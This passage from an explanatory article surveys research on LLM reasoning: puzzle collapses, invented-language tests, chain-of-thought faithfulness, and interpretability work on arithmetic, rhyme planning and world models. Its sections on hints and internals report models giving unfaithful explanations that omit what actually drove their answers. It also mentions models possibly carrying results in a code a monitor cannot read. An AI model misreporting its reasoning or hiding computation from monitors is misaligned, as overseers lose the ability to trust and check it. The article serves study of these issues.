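Khan and colleagues also objected that the Apple study didn't let the models write and run code. They gave River Crossing to OpenAI's o4-mini. Without tools, it failed the version with five pairs and a boat that holds three, and sometimes answered that the puzzle was "logically impossible". With a programming tool, it solved that version and also one with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. Its first plan for the larger puzzle was wrong, but it detected the error by running a simulation and switched to a plan that worked. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, ran a faulty plan on the same puzzle and didn't detect the mistake.

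Shojaee and colleagues compare letting a model use tools to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands the method. This is a good reason to ban tools when testing whether a model can carry out a long procedure itself. But people also use pencil and paper for long problems, and solving a problem includes deciding to write a simulation, noticing that a plan has failed and replacing it. The o4-mini case is a single demonstration, and evidence about the model and its tools together. It does show that a collapse without tools is a poor guide to what people can do with the same model.

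### What newer models do

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the results of the Apple study were "wrong" and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue" and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. No one appears to have published an independent rerun of Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or any later model, so the only source for his claim is OpenAI, which sells the models.

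The closest independent test, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), did not include GPT-5.5. It tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The paper reports high accuracy on easy versions and abrupt falls on harder ones, often of more than 50%. It also found that writing out more steps didn't reliably help.

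Their evidence of a collapse is weaker than it sounds. They place the threshold where accuracy falls fastest, but even a gradual decline has such a point. They also assume that a model that reasons would get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns would collapse, but the formula $p^m$ in their own paper predicts a steep fall for any system that makes occasional mistakes. Still, the study suggests that leading models from shortly before GPT-5.5 had limits like those in Apple's study.

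A test with mazes gives Bubeck some indirect support. According to *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 was the first model to solve all 16 mazes in the hardest group, whereas GPT-5.4 solved 13. GPT-5.5 solved only 15 mazes in total with its reasoning turned off, but 92 with a little reasoning and 96 with more. However, the test used mazes rather than the Tower of Hanoi, and the paper's subtitle says that high accuracy on mazes "does not imply visual planning".

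In Quanta Magazine, Subbarao Kambhampati explains the progress differently. He thinks the Apple study showed how many steps a model's training had prepared it to follow, and that newer models can follow more, though the improvement is uneven. If he is right, GPT-5.5 might solve the 10-disc puzzle easily in a rerun and fail at some larger number of discs. A model that had learned the algorithm could also fail at a larger number because of occasional slips, so it would be important to check where its first mistakes occurred. If slips happen at a steady rate, the first mistake should come at about the same move however many discs there are.

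### Invented languages

Most of these studies start with a familiar question and change it. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) instead made up tasks whose correct answers look very unlike ordinary text. They described the rules of invented languages to models without giving examples of correct output. If models only repeated common word sequences, as the strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view holds, they should do badly on these tasks. Berko's "wug" experiment used the same logic.

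The researchers ran each task 50 times on GPT-4o, on Alibaba's Qwen3 with and without its reasoning mode, on OLMo 2, and on a base version of Llama 3. One task checked whether models simply repeat odd material from the prompt. The prompt listed rare pairs of letters, then asked for a story either in ordinary English or in a new language built from those pairs. The rare pairs made up about 0.2% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical English story and 57% in its typical story in the new language. Both prompts contained the same list, so the instruction must have caused the difference. Only the Llama model showed no reliable difference between the two conditions.

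In another task, models had to add an irrelevant verb after every verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". All the models managed this at least some of the time. When the prompt specified that the added verb should have an unrelated meaning, they chose less closely related verbs.

The hardest tasks were translations with an answer key. One combined about 15 rules for features such as vocabulary, tense and word order, and every model's output was closer to the correct answer than random strings were. The other had about 17 rules and used mostly numbers and punctuation, so that the answer shared no characters with the prompt. Scores fell sharply on this second task. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65 and occasionally produced the exact answer. The median was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama.

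Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can form abstractions based on the meaning of an instruction, but that familiar text still strongly influences what they write. The sharp drop in performance when the symbols became unfamiliar resembles GPT-4's trouble with uncommon ciphers. The researchers don't claim to have shown human-like understanding, "much less" reasoning, and they warn that a model can succeed on a benchmark that lacks construct validity.

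The two conclusions are compatible. The correct answer to an ordinary question is also a likely one, so a model can get it right either by following the rules or by giving a likely answer, but in these tasks only the correct answer follows the rules. The study is good evidence against the view that models merely repeat common sequences. It is weaker evidence of how well they follow complicated rules, because an output that obeys one or two rules out of 15 could easily be closer to the answer than a random string. It also doesn't rule out the milder view of Bonial and colleagues, who accept that models can follow new patterns in a prompt.

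### Reading a drop, or the lack of one

Apart from GSM1k and the AIME comparison, few of the results above show whether the changed questions were harder for people, so the size of a drop is hard to interpret, as it was in the Potemkin experiment. Suppose a model falls from 95% to 80% when testers change the questions, and people fall from 90% to 78%. The model lost 15 points, but people lost 12, so only 3 points need an explanation specific to the model. If people had stayed at 90%, all 15 points would need one.

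People make mistakes on long puzzles. Utsho and colleagues give a worked example of measuring out 4 units of water with jugs that hold 3 and 5 units. Their solution stops one pour too early, with 2 units in one jug and 5 in the other, but this mistake is not good evidence that they don't understand the puzzle.

The type of mistake can help testers distinguish a shortcut from a careless error. A model that repeatedly answers 185 kiwis is probably following a rule that uses every number, whereas a model that is careless with arithmetic should give different wrong answers. Testers could also warn the model that some details may be irrelevant. If its score recovers, it can ignore them, although the warning is a hint, as is asking a model to critique a fallacious argument.

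If a model's score doesn't drop when the questions change, that rules out only the shortcuts that the change would have broken. GPT-4o's steady 95% on GSM-Symbolic is good evidence that it hadn't just memorised the answers to those 100 problems. But a program containing the 100 templates, each with a formula for the answer, would get all 5,000 versions right and fail on any problem that needed a different formula. To rule out this kind of shortcut, testers also have to change the structure of the problems, and then they need some other way to check that they haven't made them harder.

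## Whether the written chain of thought produces the answer

A reasoning model also writes out its working, which testers can read. For the problem about Beth's cookies, it might write 8 dozen, then 96, then 6. When people treat this text as direct evidence that the model reasons in the process sense, they confuse three claims that each need their own evidence. The first is that writing the text makes the model more accurate. The second is that the content of the text causes the answer, so that replacing 96 with a different number would change the result. The third is that the text correctly describes what caused the answer, which would be false if the model had memorized the 6.

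### Why writing helps

A problem is called serial when each step depends on the result of the one before. For example, if someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then reads out a long list of ways to rearrange the cups, a person finds the ball by following it move by move.

A transformer produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. A layer can combine information from many places in the text at once, but only a later layer can build on the result. One pass can therefore carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence, however long the list of moves is. If the model writes down the ball's position after every move, it runs a new pass for each move, and each pass only has to apply one move to a position already in the text.

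Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the problems a transformer can solve depend on how the number of tokens it writes before answering grows with the length of the input.

| Tokens before the answer | Example for $n$ = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | only problems whose parts it can work on side by side |
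| Proportional to $\log n$ | 10 | little more |
| Proportional to $n$ | 1,000 | also problems like the cups, with a fixed number of possible states |
| A power of $n$, such as $n^2$ | 1,000,000 | every problem that a computer can solve in a number of steps that is a power of $n$ |

The limits depend on conjectures in complexity theory that most specialists believe but nobody has proved. The positive results assume a slightly modified transformer, and they show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will produce them.

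The limits also apply only to long enough inputs. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a puzzle like the cups but with 60 possible states. Without writing out their working, two-layer models could follow about 8 moves, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. Four-layer models that wrote down the state after every move were right every time, even with 128 moves.

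### Dots in place of words

Extra tokens can help a model even if they carry no meaning, because each one gives the network another place to compute. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, used a task in which a model must determine whether a list contains three numbers whose digits in every column add up to a multiple of 10. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. Given a row of dots before the answer, a model can use each dot's position to add one pair, then check in a later layer whether a third number completes the sum. A small model with 34 million parameters reached 100% accuracy with dots, but failed on the longer lists without them.

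The model learned to use dots in place of written working only after training on a mixture of dots and written working in which no step depended on an earlier one. Training on ordinary step-by-step working didn't teach it to use the dots. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, did no better on standard benchmarks with dots than without them.

Some larger models no longer need that training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) gave two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, chains of small equations to solve without written working. Adding dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gain was much smaller on some other tasks. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose only from 21% to 24% when it had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. On a simpler sum with only one number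 to recall, the researchers copied the model's internal state at the dots from one problem into another. In about 13% of cases the model then gave the answer that matched the copied state, so it was using the dots for part of the computation.

A higher score after a long text therefore doesn't by itself show that the words matter. But a dot is the same wherever the ball is, so it can't carry the ball's position from one pass to the next. To do that, a token has to depend on the result so far.

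### Training on the wrong working

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues at Arizona State University (2025) tested whether the content of the chain of thought matters by training models on working from other problems. The problems were mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. A standard search algorithm, A*, solved each maze and printed a log of the cells it considered. The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from the solutions alone, some from solutions with the correct logs, and some from solutions with logs from other mazes.

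| Training | New mazes solved | Correct solutions with a valid log |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct logs | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Swapped logs | 83.3% | 0% |

The model trained on swapped logs always wrote a log that was wrong for the maze, then usually gave a correct path. On a different type of maze, with loops and open spaces, swapping the logs raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%. A mixture of correct and swapped logs worked less well than either alone. Valmeekam and colleagues think this suggests that a consistent format matters more than correct content.

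This is strong evidence that written working can help a model even when it isn't about the problem. The swapped logs may have acted much as dots do. But the result doesn't show that the model trained with correct logs didn't use them, because two models can learn different methods for the same task. One could test this by changing an entry in that model's log and checking whether its path changed. The model also wrote its answer, a path, one move at a time, so it could do some step-by-step computation even if the log was useless.

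Valmeekam and colleagues also emphasize that models trained on correct logs sometimes wrote an invalid log before a correct path. On longer problems, only 52% to 62% of the correct solutions had a valid log. But their checker rejected any log with even one illegal operation. A log of 3,500 tokens contains about 700 operations, so a model that got each one right 99.9% of the time would write a fully valid log only about half the time. Mistakes accumulate here as they do in the Tower of Hanoi.

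Their reinforcement learning results are harder to explain away. Further training that rewarded correct paths raised one model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions with valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In a model trained on the other type of maze, the share of valid logs rose slightly. Rewarding correct answers can therefore weaken the connection between the working and the answer, but it doesn't always.

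### Changing one step at a time

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested individual steps in the working of existing models. Their team, from Northeastern University and Berkeley, slightly changed the numbers in a step, asked the model for its answer straight away, and measured how far its confidence in its original answer had moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. A step's score is the average size of the two effects:

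$$\text{score}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|E_{\text{intact}}(s)| + |E_{\text{changed}}(s)|\big)$$

Suppose a model has just written "8 × 12 = 96" in the cookie problem. Changing 96 to 97 lowers its confidence in the answer 6 from 0.98 to 0.90, an effect of 0.08. When the earlier step is also wrong, the same change lowers its confidence from 0.70 to 0.30, an effect of 0.40. The step's score is the average of the two effects, 0.24. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less.

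On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but in some the model appeared to check its own work. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps didn't reduce its accuracy much, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined it.

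Quanta Magazine takes this as a reason to doubt that the text causes the answer. But even in the worst case, about 40% of the steps had more than a minimal effect, and the method probably undercounts them because it measures the effect on the answer right after the changed step. Early in a long solution, the model's confidence in the answer may be equally low whichever number the step contains, so the step gets a low score even if everything later builds on it. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average. The deletion test has a similar weakness, since the remaining steps may already contain the results of the deleted ones. For example, if a later line contains "96 cookies", the line that gives 8 dozen is no longer needed, but the model may have needed it to get to 96.

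The paper's training experiment gives better evidence of padding. After a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model was trained on 300 solutions with the low-scoring steps removed, its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its working shrank from an average of 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of one third.

The steps a model writes may cause its answer without logically supporting it. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had models write logical proofs that a program could check. The models often wrote invalid steps that they rejected when shown the same inference on its own. So an inability to tell good inferences from bad ones doesn't explain all of their mistakes.

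### Hints that the text leaves out

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* quotes their conclusion that such explanations "can systematically misrepresent the true reason" for an answer.

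Most later tests put a hint in the question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by an option that the model hadn't chosen. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint's influence.

Anthropic's 2025 study applied the idea to reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites rates of acknowledgement as low as 25% for some types of hint. Brauer and colleagues report that these rates were often below 20%, but much higher in other settings. Reasoning models may still be more faithful than ordinary models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which three of them were substantially more so, although that test used only hints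 about someone's opinion and one benchmark, MMLU.

Which text one reads also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* compared the chains of thought of open reasoning models with the answers shown to the user. A keyword search found that 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. If that is typical, readers who see only the final explanation miss most of the acknowledgments. A keyword search is a crude test, though, since a model can mention a hint, such as a professor's opinion, without being influenced by it.

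*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint, because an incomplete explanation isn't necessarily a false one. A pupil might glance at a neighbour's answer and then still work the problem out properly. The objection is fair when the hint is right. But researchers often choose the hinted option at random from those the model had rejected, so it is usually wrong. A chain of thought that argues for a wrong option must contain a mistake, and the hint is the most likely cause.

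Benchmark questions don't normally contain hints, but a remembered answer could influence the written reasoning just as a professor's opinion in the question does. Convincing reasoning on an old AIME problem is therefore weak evidence that the model solved the problem instead of remembering the answer.

### Mumbling and approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the Arizona State group, thinks results like these show that researchers have misunderstood what the chain of thought is for. He believes models answer by approximate retrieval. If so, the written steps may be like mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, a comparison he makes in Quanta Magazine. On this view, the words hardly matter as long as they make the right answer more likely, though related words may help.

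Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, put the idea more formally. For a task $T$, there may be some extra text $PA$ that makes the model more likely to solve it:

$$P(\text{model solves } T \text{ given } T + PA) > P(\text{model solves } T \text{ given } T)$$

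Reinforcement learning would then teach the model to write a useful $PA$ for each task. The formula does not require $PA$ to make sense to a person. Kambhampati and colleagues offer this as speculation. They accept that the text improves accuracy and that parts of it may read like sound reasoning, but they deny that users can rely on this. They describe their own experiment, in which seeing the working made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

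Kambhampati and colleagues also doubt that R1-Zero's growing chains of thought showed it was learning to think for longer, as DeepSeek claimed. They argue that its training spread the reward evenly over all the tokens in an attempt, which favours longer text. One of their own maze models wrote extremely long logs for an empty grid, where the search is trivial. On the type of maze it was trained on, however, the length of its logs closely matched the difficulty.

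Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts whether reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful chains of thought. His doubt seems reasonable, since DeepSeek's reward did not depend on the steps.

Kambhampati also argues that a model is unlikely to describe its reasoning before it answers, because this is "a much harder task than just guessing the solution". But for serial problems, guessing is the harder task. If a ball is moved a hundred times, working out its position one move at a time is much easier than guessing where it ends up.

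### When the text has to carry the computation

He and colleagues proved this as a theorem. If you replace any transformer's working with something that doesn't depend on what it wrote, such as dots, its accuracy can be no higher than the best that a fixed number of passes could achieve, however its developers trained it. On the 60-state puzzle with a long enough list of moves, that limit is the accuracy of a guess, 1 in 60 (about 1.7%), provided the usual conjectures are true. Their small models scored 100% with their own working and between 1.5% and 1.9% without it.

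The researchers also tested Qwen3 models on the puzzle, describing it as an object that turns in space. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, named the final orientation correctly 62% of the time after four turns and 29% after eight. When dots replaced its written reasoning, it scored at most 3%. But without written reasoning, the models did equally badly on two similar puzzles that a single pass can solve in theory. Their failure therefore reflects what they had learned as well as the theoretical limit on a single pass.

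Nobody knows how well a model could do on mathematics benchmarks in a single pass, so He and colleagues altered the models' written working, made them answer immediately, and measured the change in their scores. They tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Replacing the working lowered the four models' scores by between 52 and 60 points on MATH-500, a selection of problems from MATH, and lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 82 points on the 2024 AIME.

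Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by no more than 4.5 points. This is weak support for the mumbling hypothesis, because the shuffled text usually still contained a sentence stating the answer, which the model could copy. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting all the text. If the words helped only by prompting recall, they should still help a little in a different order. Some of the drop may be due to scrambled text being unusual, since Brauer and colleagues found that scrambled counting also helped less than counting in order.

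The most informative result, shown in the table, is how Qwen3-32B scored on the 2024 AIME when it could use only the beginning of its own chain of thought.

| Share of the working kept | Accuracy | Problems whose answer already appeared in that part |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The model hardly ever got a problem right before it had written the answer down. So on these problems it hadn't reached the right answer early and then written unnecessary text. This shows that the final answer depended on the content of the text. It doesn't prove that each step followed from the one before, since the model might have retrieved a solution piece by piece.

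These results are consistent with the finding that many steps are decorative, because a model can need the text even if much of it is padding. They also don't show that the working is faithful. He and colleagues point out that their theorems don't require the text to be readable, so a model could carry its results forward in a code that nobody else understands. In practice, the text may still be more informative on harder tasks. Brauer and colleagues cite work which found that models struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor when they can't do the task without writing.

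### Which models the evidence covers

All the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative results, especially from small open models, may not carry over to the newest systems. This caution matters most for the training experiments. The evidence that models learn as well from irrelevant working as from correct working comes from the 380-million-parameter maze models, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and Llama and Qwen models that the Arizona State group trained to answer questions. Nobody appears to have shown this for a leading model. The finding that models need special training to use dots came from a far smaller model and does not hold for several large ones.

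Zhao and colleagues found decorative steps even in models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters. The results from erasing the working come from models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The theorem by He and colleagues covers transformers of any size, but it doesn't establish how long a problem must be before a particular model needs to write out steps. A model with more layers can do more in one pass, so steps that a small model needs might be decorative in a larger one.

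The main closed model in these tests is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. To repeat the experiments that change or erase the chain of thought, researchers need to see the raw text and give the model an edited version. They can do that with open models, but the companies with the strongest closed models don't release the raw text.

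## What studies of the models' internals have found

A language model produces each token of its written working by passing numbers through the layers of its network. Researchers with a copy of the model can record these numbers, change some of them, and see what happens to the answer. Critics of benchmarks ask for a theory of the procedure a model follows, and these experiments could eventually supply one. Researchers have come close to this for some very small networks, but they have explained only parts of how large models do a few tasks.

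### One question, traced through the network

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first. The model might do something similar, or it might have stored a direct link between Dallas and Austin. The answer would be the same in either case.

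The network has two main types of component. Attention heads copy information from one token to another, and MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) process the information at each token. Researchers call the numbers that these components put out activations. A technique called activation patching tests which components an answer depends on. For the Dallas question, it would work like this:

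1. Run the model on a similar prompt with a different answer, such as the same sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas, and store the activations. The answer is "Sacramento".
2. Run the model on the Dallas prompt and note how probable "Austin" and "Sacramento" are.
3. Run the Dallas prompt again, but replace one component's activations with the stored ones. Every later component then works with the replaced numbers.
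4. Compare the probabilities. If "Sacramento" has become much more likely, the component carries information that affects the answer.

Repeating this for every component reveals a circuit. The method locates the important information but doesn't identify it, so a component could be carrying the city, the state or the final answer.

Researchers also try to identify the information with circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed at Anthropic. Single neurons in a large model often respond to several unrelated things, so they train a substitute for the MLP layers, made of "features" that are each active only occasionally and often match something a person can name. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly the active features influenced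 one another and the answer, removed the connections that made little difference, and grouped related features by hand. In the diagram for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, features for "capital" activated features for naming a capital, and together these made "Austin" more likely.

The diagram describes the substitute, which only approximates the model, so the researchers tested the diagram against the model itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features, it named other state capitals.

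On this prompt, an unwritten step both supports and causes the answer, which is what reasoning as process requires. But the diagram also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step path. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths of some kind for almost every prompt they studied. A model can therefore both reason and use a shortcut to produce a single answer.

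### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model writes rhymes. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

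The researchers then took 25 other poems and activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended its next line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In a poem about boxes of books, for instance, the stories now made the pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit". The new lines often failed to rhyme, and one of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare". Still, the features affected the earlier words in the line as well as the last one, so a model trained on next-token prediction can prepare for words that come much later.

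It is unclear how often the model plans a rhyme in advance. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned a rhyme, or it may have planned one that the features did not capture.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these show only a small part of what the model computed. They are good evidence that a commercial model sometimes uses intermediate steps, but they don't show how often it does so on a benchmark.

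### Addition on a clock

The most complete account of a network's procedure comes from a system much simpler than a language model. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, but with 113 numbers instead of 12, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 − 113).

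The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. For a number $a$, it computes the sine and cosine of $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. It then combines two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

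$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so adding 5 hours to 10 o'clock means adding 150 degrees to 300 degrees. The cosines of 300 and 150 degrees are 0.5 and −0.87, and the sines are −0.87 and 0.5. The identities then give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 for the sum. That angle is 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock, which is correct.

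The network then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer. On the 12-hour clock, 3 scores 1, 4 scores 0.87 and 9 scores −1. With 113 numbers and $k = 1$, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, too close to tell apart reliably. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

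Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the computation. The network did no better than guessing without the five key frequencies, but slightly better than before without the other 95% of the frequencies. Replacing its output with a weighted sum of the five cosines also improved performance, lowering the loss on new pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

This explanation is very close to an engineer's understanding of how a calculator works. It also shows that training on a sample of answers can produce a general procedure instead of a lookup table. But the network memorised the answers first, and its score on the training pairs was already perfect then, so that score could not be used to tell when the general procedure had replaced the memorised answers.

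Researchers can miss a procedure that a network has learned if their mathematical tool doesn't suit the task, as happened with modular multiplication. Networks learn that task too, but earlier studies found a confusing mixture of frequencies inside them and no clear procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the studies' tool, which suits addition but not multiplication. With a more suitable tool, it finds that the network converts multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5.

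### Three accounts of arithmetic in language models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four open language models with 6 billion to 70 billion parameters. They replaced activations from a problem such as 226 − 68 with activations from an unrelated one, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much less likely the right answer became and how much more likely the other problem's answer became. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it could solve. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough to compute the answers.

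Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range slightly more likely. Others respond to a property of one of the numbers in the problem, such as whether it is even. To see how such rules can combine, suppose the right answer is 158. If one neuron makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does so for answers from 140 to 165, and a third for answers that end in 8, then 158 is the only number that all three make more likely.

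The researchers could assign 91% of the important neurons to types like these. When they switched off one type, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29% on the problems that fit its pattern, and by less on other problems. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined nearly the same models and gave a different account. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, for example, 47 has the same position as 7 and 17. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring:

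$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

The four values of $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix $C$ converts these nine quantities into the model's activations.

To test this, the researchers changed the first number in a sum and patched in the helix for the original number. On their scale, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the model's actual activations. They think the models then rotate the helices for two numbers to get the helix for their sum, much as the one-layer network does. But they couldn't find where the models apply the trigonometric identities, so this part of the account remains a hypothesis.

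The two accounts may be partly different descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 can be described as following a heuristic or as responding to a position on the circle that repeats every 10. Nikankin and colleagues consider circular codes only part of the mechanism. The two accounts still lead to different predictions about errors, because an exact rotation should work equally well for every pair of numbers, whereas a collection of separate rules could fail for some groups of pairs. GPT-J, the model that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied most closely, got 80.5% of the sums of two numbers below 100 right, so if it uses rotation, it does so imperfectly.

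Lindsey and colleagues found yet another arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Only 95 fits both. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Schools teach that method, but the model's features weren't using it, so the explanation was clearly unfaithful.

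The features that handle the last digit also work outside sums. They were active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1995 because the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. The model had evidently learned part of addition in a form it could use in quite different texts, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised sums.

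### Boards, streets and orbits

Researchers have also asked whether networks trained only on sequences form an internal model of whatever produced them. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They reported that the transformer nearly always proposed legal moves. They could also read the contents of each square from the transformer's activations using a probe, which is a small trained classifier.

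A probe alone is weak evidence, because it can pick up information that the network doesn't use. The researchers therefore changed the activations to represent a different disc on one square. The network then proposed moves that were legal on the altered board, so it was using its representation of the board to choose them. Nikankin and colleagues mention later work that found such a network relies on many heuristics. Both findings could be right, since many local rules together might keep track of a board quite well.

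For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa, who also worked on the Potemkin study, and his colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns and could find routes between places. But two journeys that reach the same corner should allow the same next turns, and the networks often treated them differently. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the networks' routes, it contained many streets that don't exist and couldn't exist. The networks also performed much worse when they were forced to make occasional detours.

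The detours are the most important part of this result because a traveller who knew the correct map and a network that had learned an incoherent one would both do well on ordinary journeys. Good results on additional ordinary journeys would suggest that the network can handle others like them, but not that it can handle journeys with roads closed.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. If it had learned Newton's law of gravity, it should have applied that law to the new task, but the forces it predicted implied a nonsensical law that changed with the sample of solar systems.

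The result shows that accurate predictions of orbits are poor evidence that a network has learned Newton's law in particular. It doesn't show that the network had learned nothing general, since Kepler also predicted orbits well without knowing that law. Vafa's networks each learned from a single type of sequence, whereas commercial language models also learn from physics textbooks and descriptions of cities. The results are therefore a reason to be cautious about what accurate prediction implies, but not direct evidence about commercial models.

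### Unwritten words in newer models

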